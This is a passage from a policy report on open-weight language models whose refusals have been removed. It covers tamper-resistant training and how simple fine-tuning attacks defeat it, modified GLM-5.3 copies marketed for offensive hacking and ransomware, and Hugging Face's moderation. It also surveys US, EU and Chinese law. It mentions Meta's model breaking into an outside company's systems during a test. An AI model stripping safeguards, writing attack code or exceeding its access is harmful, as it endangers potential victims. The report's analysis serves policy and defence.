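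Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins.

### Tamper-resistant training

Developers can use tamper-resistant training on a model that has already been pre-trained, when it is too late to filter the pre-training data. The method is meant to make it hard for further training to restore dangerous knowledge or remove the model's refusals.

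Casper and colleagues report that the best of these methods last for several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outside researchers test them, although the people who develop them often describe them as surviving thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested two prominent methods and found that simple attacks succeeded between 16% and 96% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

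Part of the problem is that each research group has chosen its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026), the toolkit that the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI used to test 21 models, applies a common set of nine attacks to make results comparable. A model that withstands all nine may still be unsafe, because attackers can devise others. Casper and colleagues aren't sure that anyone can build in enough resistance to make misuse much harder, since thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

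### Keeping some or all of the weights

Keeping the weights private prevents others from modifying them unless someone steals them, but the developer gives up the attention and outside research that an open release attracts.

Developers have a few options short of a full release, but none seems ready for a large model. A developer could publish most of a model and run the rest on its own computers, so that nobody could use the model without its cooperation. But the constant exchange of data would slow the model down, and attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only with the developer's help, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, and even a typical small language model has eight billion. Tying a model to approved hardware would require specialised equipment that many users and developers don't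 have. Casper and colleagues see these methods mainly as temporary stages before a full release.

Withholding weights also protects the public only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. The delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time well, but the developer permanently gives up its open release for a few months of safety.

### Who pays, and does care cost a developer its place?

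Casper and colleagues reviewed what the developers of ten widely downloaded models from 2025 reported about their safeguards. The table shows their counts alongside the safeguards' main drawbacks.

| Measure | Main cost to the developer | Developers that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | Under 1% extra computing in *Deep Ignorance*, and the loss of some harmless text | 6 of 10 |
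| Testing deliberately altered versions | Specialist staff and possibly millions of dollars in computing | 1 of 10 (OpenAI) |
| Staged release | Delay | 0 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Research, and often some loss of general ability | 0 of 10 |

Developers may have taken measures that they didn't report. Some of the six also described selecting data for later training, which may do less to keep knowledge out of a model than filtering before pre-training. Z.AI's entry is blank throughout because the count covers GLM-4.5, which came out a year before the GLM-5.3 delay.

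The developer pays for most of these measures, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who avoid an attack without knowing it. The measures can also make a model less useful to legitimate users. A vaccine researcher, for example, may find that a filtered model knows too little about viruses. Taxpayers and donors have paid for some of the research. *Deep Ignorance* was a joint project of EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and AISI, a government body, and used donated chips. Any company can now use the published method for free.

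Developers have little evidence that testing or a short delay will lose them users. OpenAI tested gpt-oss and filtered its data, and people still downloaded it millions of times a month. GLM-5.3 had hundreds of thousands of recorded downloads despite the two-week wait. These figures don't show how popular either model would have been without these measures.

Measures that users notice are more likely to put a developer at a disadvantage. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Security teams such as Hugging Face's have turned to GLM-5.2 because it would do work that closed models refused. A developer that filtered out hacking knowledge or made refusals very hard to remove would probably lose some of those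 users to a less careful competitor.

A developer's safeguards might also do little to prevent harm. If four of five equally capable models have good safeguards, a criminal can download the fifth, and the harm may be almost as great as if the other four developers had spent nothing on safeguards. Safeguards make the most difference in a model that is clearly ahead of every other open-weight model, because a criminal then has no equally good alternative. Developers of such models also have the most to gain from publishing before a competitor catches up.

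Casper and colleagues write that private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards. Some major developers even use legal terms or technical barriers that hinder outsiders who want to test safeguards in good faith and who would be doing part of the developers' safety work for them.

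## What can hosting platforms and monitoring do?

Once a developer has published a model, the site that stores the files can still make an unrestricted version harder to get. Hugging Face can delete a page, make it less prominent or require people to fill out a form before downloading its files. It can't control copies that people have already downloaded.

### What Hugging Face's policy forbids

*Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the policy as it stood in May 2026. The policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code".

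The ban on content designed for break-ins depends on purpose. A model without refusals will help with a break-in, but it isn't clearly designed for that, because it will also help with a murder scene in a novel. The ban on generating malicious code might apply, since an unrestricted model will write malware for anyone who asks, but the original GLM-5.3 also built working attacks for testers. If the ban covered every model that can write malicious code, it would cover some of the most popular original models on the site.

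Another rule provides a stronger case against unrestricted models. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders whose content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material must first take steps to reduce the risk of misuse. Many unrestricted text models could write such material, and removing a model's refusals increases that risk. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues treat uploading an uncensored model as a violation of the policy. Hugging Face must either read its rules more narrowly or enforce them loosely, because it hosts thousands of these models, openly labeled as such.

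Hugging Face could act against unrestricted models without changing its policy. ConductAtlas notes that the policy lets the company moderate content outside the listed categories. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* records that the policy also allows unranking, a milder penalty than removal. Unranking presumably makes a page harder to find but leaves it available to anyone with the link.

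GitHub has a more permissive rule for a similar problem. It allows "dual-use" material, such as code that demonstrates an attack, because security researchers learn from it. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict a particular item to disrupt an ongoing attack. This exception works for code that investigators can find on a victim's computer, but it would rarely apply to a language model, because a model normally stays on the attacker's machine and leaves little trace in the attack.

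### The GLM-5.3 removal

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a modified GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same account still offered another modified GLM-5.3, which its maker claimed refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The account also offered an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1.

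The deleted model's title can't fully explain why Hugging Face removed it. Another modifier's version of GLM-5.3, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", was still available, and its makers claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

The simplest explanation is that users reported only one of the pages. Lin and colleagues say Hugging Face steps in only after users complain. The company's head of communications gave a slightly different account in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, saying staff are always working to identify content that breaks the rules, including content that people report.

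If a platform's rule depends on a model's advertised purpose, modifiers can easily get around it by uploading the same weights under a less revealing name. The new names would still do some good by making attack tools harder to find for people looking for them, but they would also make the models harder for researchers to count.

### What Nvidia's purchase could change

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and it expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of the chipmaker's push into software and development tools. According to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for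 AI" and use it to hurt rivals.

Until the sale closes, Hugging Face is responsible for its own decisions. The legal position may not change much afterwards, because a parent company isn't normally liable for what its subsidiary does, and the American law that protects hosts from claims over other people's uploads applies regardless of who owns the host.

Outside pressure could change more. Critics could direct complaints at Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, which needs government approval for acquisitions. But Nvidia also has reasons to leave models alone. It sells the chips that run them, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder", and has published more than 500 models of its own on the site. If Hugging Face removed versions of a competitor's model on safety grounds, the competitor could accuse Nvidia of the conduct the Justice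 Department is asking about.

Nvidia's announcement mentions improving safety and model evaluation, but it doesn't mention models without refusals.

### Are redistributors the best place to act?

More than a thousand accounts publish original unrestricted models, while three accounts made about half of the smaller copies that run on home computers. 10a Labs concludes that a change at a few accounts that redistribute models would affect more of the supply than similar action against the accounts that modify them.

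One of those three accounts, which had published 936 copies (about 11% of the total), provides a partial test of removal. Its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't report who removed them or why, so the owner may have left voluntarily. It says the copies persist elsewhere but doesn't report how many.

At most 27% of the 3,471 originals would have lost their only small copy. This limit assumes that each of the 936 copies came from a different original and that nobody else had copied those originals. The real share is probably much lower, since redistributors often copy the same popular models and may post several versions of one original.

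A better test would count how many of the originals this account copied had a small copy from someone else 30 and 90 days after the account vanished. Hugging Face could probably do this with its own records. If most had a replacement within a month, removing redistributors would achieve little more than removing modifiers does.

If a platform removes unrestricted models, users seem likely to replace them, since the original models stay online and converting them is largely automatic. Something similar happened with image models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users moved more than 5,000 models that imitate real people to Hugging Face after another model-sharing site banned such models under pressure from payment companies.

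Those users found a second host with looser rules. Unrestricted text models already have other hosts, and a third of those that Lin and colleagues identified were on at least one of five other platforms. People can also send files to each other directly, which is practical for small models. At 100 megabits per second, a 4-gigabyte model takes a little over five minutes to download, while GLM-5.3 at 4 bits per weight takes more than eight hours. Removal from big hosts therefore causes more inconvenience for people who want the largest models, which are also the best at hacking. Still, anyone who can run GLM-5.3 has probably rented a server with a much faster connection.

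Removing whole accounts can also take many ordinary models offline. The third of the large redistributors has converted more than 26,000 models, and only 6% of them are unrestricted, so closing that account would remove more than 24,000 ordinary models. Deleting individual files avoids that problem but takes more work.

Distribution may depend even more on one catalogue of ready-to-run models than on the redistributors. 10a Labs found that 43% of the applications it identified on GitHub mention this catalogue in their instructions, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. If the catalogue dropped a model family that 30% of the applications use, programmers would have to find it elsewhere and change their instructions. Most could do so in an afternoon, but a beginner following a guide might give up. The redistributors matter most for models that no popular catalogue carries.

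### What four kinds of monitoring can see

A host has to know which models lack refusals before it can decide what to remove. Researchers have tried four ways of tracking these models after release.

| Kind of monitoring | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model descriptions | Models whose makers advertise the lack of safeguards | Models with bland names; whether the model behaves as described |
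| Family trees | Unlabelled models made from known unrestricted ones | Models whose makers don't disclose what they started from |
| Download statistics | Which models attract the most attention | Who downloads them, why, and copies from elsewhere |
| Applications | What programmers build and which models they choose | Private code and services that hide their model |

None of the four can see private use on a user's own machine.

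Searching model descriptions is the easiest method, and it works because most people who modify models want others to find them. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used it on thousands of image models from two sites and found a huge rise in easily accessible models for making deepfakes, or fake images of identifiable people. But the method depends on uploaders describing their models honestly, and if hosts delete models because of their descriptions, uploaders have a reason to write less.

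Tracing what a model was built from can help identify it as uncensored when its description doesn't. Lin and colleagues linked 17,104 language models to the models and datasets used to make them. They started with 1,218 models they had already identified as uncensored and 171 labelled training datasets, then used software to infer the status of the rest from these links. For example, one model's page didn't mention safeguards but listed a dataset of harmful examples used in training. When the researchers tested that model, it answered about 93% of harmful requests.

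They also checked a random sample of 84 models that the software had classed as uncensored, and all 84 were. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, or roughly 400 of the 11,598 models they found. A more serious weakness is that uploaders supply most of the information about a model's parents. 10a Labs couldn't identify the original model behind 6.3% of its repositories, and that share would probably rise if hosts started deleting models because of their parents. Hosts could then compare the weights themselves, since an abliterated model is still very similar to the one it came from.

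Download statistics are more useful to the host than to anyone outside. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses the host's internal records, which count each user at most once per model per day. Automated software can still make an old model look popular, so the study counts only downloads of models less than a year old. It found that one group, which repackages models for home computers, received 16.4% of downloads of models released between August 2024 and August 2025, more than any developer. Those were mostly ordinary models, but the result supports the 10a Labs view that repackaged copies matter to real users.

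A host could use such figures to review the most downloaded models first.

Applications come closest to showing how people use these models. 10a Labs found nine programs on GitHub built specifically to generate malware, which a model's own page would not have revealed. Lin and colleagues also found that at least 25.5% of the open models behind the websites they studied were being used in breach of their licences, which may give the models' developers a reason to complain to the sites' hosts. But GitHub shows at most 1,000 results per search, and criminals have little reason to post their code publicly.

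### Sexual images of real people

The law and Hugging Face's own policy are much clearer about tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, and the EU now bans AI systems that make them or that make intimate images of adults without consent. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made "without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors.

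Hugging Face also has more control over these tools than over downloaded files, because many of them are Spaces, small applications that visitors use on the site through their web browsers.

For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face with an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman. Seven undressed her in response to a short, plain request. It also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the images they produced, and none checked the requests or pictures that users submitted, according to a 2026 letter to Hugging Face from Senator Margaret Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee.

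To see what people wanted, AI Forensics set up its own image editors and didn't advertise them for sexual use. They received 1,081 submissions in a week, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. The researchers classed about 790 of them (73%) as sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or sexualise a person, and 6.7%, or about 53, involved a minor. A few image editors can't show how people use Hugging Face as a whole. The test shows that a host can measure misuse when a tool runs online, but nobody could collect the same data about a text model running on a laptop.

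Hugging Face has acknowledged a gap in safeguards among some makers of image tools. It has also reportedly argued that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform isn't technically possible. AI Forensics responded in August with a prototype that tests whether each application can make such images, and it automatically found some that can. Testing an application once is much easier than checking everything its users do, so the prototype doesn't refute Hugging Face's claim. But it would let Hugging Face find the worst tools without waiting for a complaint.

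When Transformer's journalists sent Hugging Face a list of models for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, the company removed only some of them, even though it explicitly bans such content. Hosts will probably do worse with text models, because their staff would first have to agree on which ones break the rules.

Both cases are also difficult because the harm depends on what users request. 404 Media points out that a model that imitates a real person produces sexual images only if someone asks for them, and that the policy doesn't explicitly forbid making the model. Hugging Face could say the same of a text model that will write ransomware.

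### Mistakes, research and private power

Mistaken removals are a bigger problem than the accuracy of the best methods suggests. Lin and colleagues' family-tree method was right 99% of the time, but about two-thirds of the models they studied were uncensored by their definition. Hugging Face has more than 3 million models, of which perhaps 12,000, or 0.4%, are unrestricted. If a test with the same accuracy covered the whole site, it would correctly flag about 11,900 models and wrongly flag about 29,900, so about 72% of the flags would be mistaken.

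A host could reduce the errors by testing only language models and having a person check each result before removing a model. Hugging Face accepts complaints from uploaders about its decisions, and its policy describes an out-of-court appeal. A wrongly removed model may still be unavailable for weeks, which is a problem for a company whose software downloads it every morning.

Research could suffer too. The programmer who automated abliteration claims that most demand for these models comes from legitimate research, though he can't check how people use them. Alan Woodward, who criticised Hugging Face for making the models so widely available, accepts that they help security professionals investigate flaws. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor who studies technology ethics, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks.

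Removing unrestricted copies would probably not affect most defensive work, as Hugging Face's use of an ordinary GLM-5.2 in July suggests. For researchers who need a model without refusals, a host could keep the files behind a form and approve each applicant. Some applicants would leak copies, but most unrestricted models differ only slightly from thousands of others, so a leak would matter less than it would for a newly released frontier model.

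The objection about power is harder to answer, because a few companies would decide which models people can easily get, often without explaining themselves. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* describes an earlier case in which the site deleted models that imitated China's leader and kept those that imitated an American president. Uneven decisions like this invite suspicion of political pressure, whatever the real reason. Payment companies, which have no particular knowledge of AI, got the other model-sharing site to change its rules. If Nvidia, which makes models and sells the chips they run on, completes its purchase, it will also decide which of its competitors' models break the rules.

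Publishing the reason for each removal would make a platform's limits clearer. If Hugging Face had explained in one sentence why it deleted one version of GLM-5.3 and kept the other, modifiers, researchers and critics would have learned where the limit was.

### Who pays for moderation?

Reviewing the openly labelled models would be cheap. 10a Labs counted between 879 and 1,077 uploads a month in early 2026. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 uploads would take about 333 hours a month to review, or two full-time employees. At $50 an hour, that is about $200,000 a year, which is very little for a company that Nvidia values at almost $13 billion.

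Testing how models behave costs more. Lin and colleagues considered it infeasible because installing a model takes at least ten minutes. For 3 million models, that is 500,000 hours, or $1 million at $2 per chip-hour. Running the tests would add to this, and the largest models need many chips at once. But many of the 3 million aren't language models, and a host would need to test the existing models only once. Most university researchers couldn't afford the total, but Nvidia could.

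Outsiders currently do some of the monitoring for free. A non-profit audited the image tools, and journalists compiled lists of models that broke the rules. Users can also report a page, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion, so a woman who reports a model made to produce sexual images of her would draw attention to it. In the letter, Hassan asks the company how someone in that position is supposed to notify it.

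The host could pass the cost on to uploaders. A charge for accounts that post hundreds of models a month would fall mainly on large redistributors, not hobbyists who publish one. It would also fall on people who convert thousands of harmless models so that others can run them at home, and they could move to a site that charges nothing and checks less.

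## What have governments done, and what options remain?

No government seems to have made it a crime to remove a text model's refusals or to publish the modified model. Existing rules mostly cover large developers, companies that run AI services, and people who use AI to commit crimes. In the United States, the main federal scheme for testing new models is voluntary and leaves out open-weight models, and Congress has not passed a law on the subject.

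### The June order and the testing framework

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the relevant section of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing a model.

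The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. Officials added the exemption for open models when they worked out the details of the testing framework. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said that it targets the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and doesn't apply to open-weight ones. Modified copies of open-weight models are therefore exempt too. Early testing would do little about those copies anyway, because anyone else could make a similar one from the public original during the 30 days.

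The White House finished the framework on 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies. More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked it to publish the text (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). They argued that secrecy favours the biggest laboratories because most smaller and open-source developers had not seen the rules.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) explains that a voluntary scheme could work like a licence because a company that refuses to cooperate may expect export controls or some other intervention. This threat matters a lot to Anthropic, which lost the use of two models to such an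 intervention in June, but much less to a Chinese developer and not at all to a hobbyist with an anonymous account.

### What Congress is considering

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been drafting the most ambitious federal bill. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and a developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan adds that the draft would override state AI laws and cover only models with the most advanced capabilities.

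A power to block releases could matter a great deal for open-weight models, because the government could use it before anyone had a copy. But it would be far easier to use against Meta than against Z.AI. The bill may also be narrow. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz described the bill's subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which would leave out fraud and probably most hacking. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and no text seems to have appeared since.

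Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, contains mandatory requirements, unlike the June order. It's unclear whether they would extend to open-weight models. Earlier that month, Congress advanced a bill that would instead promote the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publicising those risks might dissuade a bank from using Qwen, but it's unlikely to deter someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse requests.

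| Measure | Open-weight models | Modified copies | Foreign developers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Not excluded | Not mentioned | Could volunteer | In force since 2 June |
| Testing framework | Exempt | Exempt | Not the target | In use, but unpublished in mid-October |
| Senate draft | Unclear; most advanced models only | Probably not | Unclear, and hard to enforce | Talks stalled in late September |
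| American AI Security Act | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Introduced on 18 September |
| Bill promoting US open models | Promotes American ones | No known limits | Warns users about Chinese models | Advancing in early September |

House members have proposed their own rules for the largest developers. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A scam that took $20,000 from each victim would need more than 50,000 victims in one incident to pass the damage threshold.

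The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Developers can't switch off downloaded copies, so applying the requirement to those copies would effectively ban publishing the most advanced weights, while exempting them would leave unrestricted versions unaffected.

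### Why export controls fail once weights are public

An export control works when someone holds something others want and needs a licence to send it abroad. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even someone inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

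The legal basis was uncertain. An essay in the Harvard Law Review discusses whether a company has "exported" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. But the order had an immediate effect because the models ran on computers Anthropic controlled. The government lifted the controls about three weeks later, according to *The crypto wars are back this time over AI models*, a blog post by the security company Corgea.

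The same order would fail against public weights for several reasons. Nobody is in a position to apply for a licence, because downloads need no approval and anyone who has a copy can pass it on. American export rules also generally exclude published material. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises it for leaving out published weights. (The Trump administration abandoned that rule a few months later.)

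Congress could remove the exclusion, but developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. According to an article in Just Security, an online journal, this would defeat the purpose of open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. Removing the exclusion also wouldn't bind Z.AI, which publishes its weights from China. An American who downloads GLM-5.3 is importing the model, and export controls don't cover imports.

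Khawam concludes that export controls can still work at the right points in the chain. The earliest is the supply of chips, since a developer that can't train a model can't publish it. Later points are the cloud companies that rent out computing power and the companies that host models or sell access to them. The earlier estimates for GLM-5 and GLM-5.3 give an idea of what controls on computing would have to catch.

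| Activity | Computing needed | Could controls on chips or cloud computing catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run of GLM-5 | About 3,300 chips for 60 days | Possibly |
| Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 | 8 chips for about 11 days | Only by checking very ordinary customers |
| Running GLM-5.3 at 4 bits per weight | 4 chips for as long as the user needs it | Only by checking very ordinary customers |
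| Running a model with eight billion weights | A laptop | No |

Chip controls could slow the development of the next GLM, though it would be hard to keep as few as 3,300 chips out of a country as large as China. The controls don't affect models that are already public. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities. The Commerce Department proposed requiring them to report some foreign customers who train large models, but the proposal never took effect, and it would not have covered someone who rents eight chips for less than two weeks to modify a model.

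Governments can act more easily against companies that sell access to unrestricted models, because these companies have customers, bank accounts and a business to protect. Officials have also considered acting against particular Chinese models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the options included making companies liable for hosting the models and putting Moonshot AI on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may send to a foreign firm. A listing might make chips harder for Moonshot to get, but it wouldn't stop Americans from downloading its model Kimi K3.

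### State laws and the hobbyist

State governments have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", those that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework.

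California's definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing a person has used or plans to use, so a person doesn't become one just by starting from a model that someone else trained. At the speed and price used earlier, 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. A hobbyist who removes the refusals from GLM-5.3 and posts the result needs about 2,200 chip-hours, or 0.003% as many. A hobbyist who gives the files away also has no revenue from them.

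New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers above it will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither law is aimed at individuals who share models on Hugging Face from a home computer.

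The start-up that sells access to an altered GLM-5.3 is almost certainly outside these laws as well. Even Z.AI may be outside California's, since GLM-5's main training run is estimated to have used only about 7% of the computing needed to reach the law's threshold. The thresholds make sense for laws about catastrophes, because they spare small companies the paperwork and focus on developers with large budgets. But they are based on the assumption that danger comes from expensive training, and someone who modifies an existing model gets most of what makes it dangerous without paying for the training.

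### Europe's ban on a use

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban depends on what a system produces, regardless of the supplier's size or the cost of training, so it is much better suited to regulating small modifiers than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The AI Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to banned practices. The image tools that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face look like obvious targets of the ban. A hobbyist might still argue that giving away a model file isn't a commercial activity and so doesn't put a system on the market. The file may also be only one component of the finished system that the ban covers.

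A ban of this kind works best when the forbidden output has no legitimate use. Hardly anyone has a good reason to make sexual images of a real person without consent, so a developer can block them with little effect on honest users. Lawmakers would find a similar rule for text much harder to write. A ban on models that produce attack code would stop security teams from using them to test their own systems, and a convincing phishing message looks much like an ordinary email from a bank.

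### China's rules

China matters more than any other foreign government because nearly half of new modified models are built on Chinese ones. Its main rules for AI that generates text or images are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms.

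To pass a 2024 Chinese technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions it should not answer and at most 5% of a set it should answer. Much of the prohibited material is political, so a model can pass and still help with hacking. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, which is consistent with this.

The measures exempt developers who don't serve the mainland public, so they don't clearly apply to weights published for people abroad. Z.AI has to follow them for its chatbot in China, but they don't require it to check how easily someone could remove the refusals from a downloaded copy. Z.AI's safety delay for GLM-5.3 was apparently the first of its kind in China, which also suggests the law hadn't required such delays. Beijing could change the rules quickly. MacCarthy hopes US-China AI safety talks planned for September will lead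 to joint limits on dangerous models.

### Four options and who would pay

Governments can restrict what developers release, regulate the sites that host models, punish people who misuse models, or pay for better defences. Each option places the burden on a different group.

| Option | Who would pay | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting releases | Developers, and users who lose cheap or private models | Weights that are already public, and developers abroad |
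| Regulating hosts | Hosts, and uploaders whose models they delay or wrongly remove | Direct sharing, and hosts abroad |
| Punishing misuse | Taxpayers, through police and courts; victims have already paid | Offenders whom nobody can identify or arrest |
| Funding defence | Taxpayers, software makers, or developers through a levy | Harm that no technical defence prevents, such as most fraud |

**Restricting releases.** MacCarthy makes the best case for limits. He opposes a general ban on open-weight models but argues that they should face the same safety reviews as closed ones and be banned if they fail. One of his examples is Meta, which disclosed in August that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had got into an outside company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees that as no reason to test it less strictly. There is a good argument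 for testing it more strictly, since a release is permanent.

MacCarthy is less convincing on how a ban would work. He argues that criminals would need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a big cloud company to run them, and that an American ban could reach both. This is a fair point about GLM-5.3, which most people can run only on rented machines, but not about a small model that fits on a laptop and that people can send to each other. He accepts that the main gap in a ban is companies and customers abroad, and proposes making safety reviews a condition of selling any model in the US, which would give Z.AI a reason to cooperate if it wants American customers.

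On the other side, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). It argues that benefits such as lower AI costs reach companies in many industries. A company that spends $1 million a year on a closed model could save around $500,000 by switching to GLM-5.2. The group's members would gain from continued access, but so would hospitals, universities and small firms that have no lobbyists in Washington.

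American limits on open-weight models could also backfire. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the US would probably not slow China's progress, and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. People who modify models work on whatever is popular, so they would presumably switch too.

The US Constitution may limit this option too. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. American courts normally expect a body that licenses speech to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge. The Senate draft's right to challenge a blocked release in court would partly meet these expectations.

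*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes protecting leading laboratories from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give American companies an alternative to Qwen and make outside testing routine. It would also give people who remove models' refusals a regular supply of new models to modify, so the evaluators would have to test versions without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

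**Regulating hosts.** People who disagree about restricting releases agree more about regulating hosts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls on policymakers to abandon export controls that don't work, but argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. There are few hosts, and they can see what people upload. They could review models openly labelled as unrestricted for perhaps $200,000 a year, based on the earlier estimate.

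A host facing large penalties might delete any model it had doubts about, since it loses little by removing a stranger's model. Rules based on nationality would be especially crude. If American hosts became liable for Chinese models, they would have reason to remove ordinary Qwen models that companies rely on, while the 57% of modified models that come from Western originals would stay online. A rule requiring hosts to act on specific complaints and publish their reasons would cost less and do less damage, though uploaders could still move elsewhere.

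**Punishing misuse** is the option fairest to honest users, because only people who commit crimes face a penalty. It also applies regardless of which model the criminal used or who modified it. Under the June order, the Attorney General must prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, using existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud.

The weakness of criminal punishment is that few offenders get caught. Suppose a scam brings in $20,000 and one in 200 ends in a conviction. A fraudster who cared only about money would give up only if the penalty, including time in prison, felt worse than losing $4 million. Someone in a country that won't extradite them may face almost no risk. Punishment also comes after the harm, which makes it a poor answer to an attack that could kill thousands of people. Some Democrats would shift more of the cost to developers. One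 House member released draft legislation in October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

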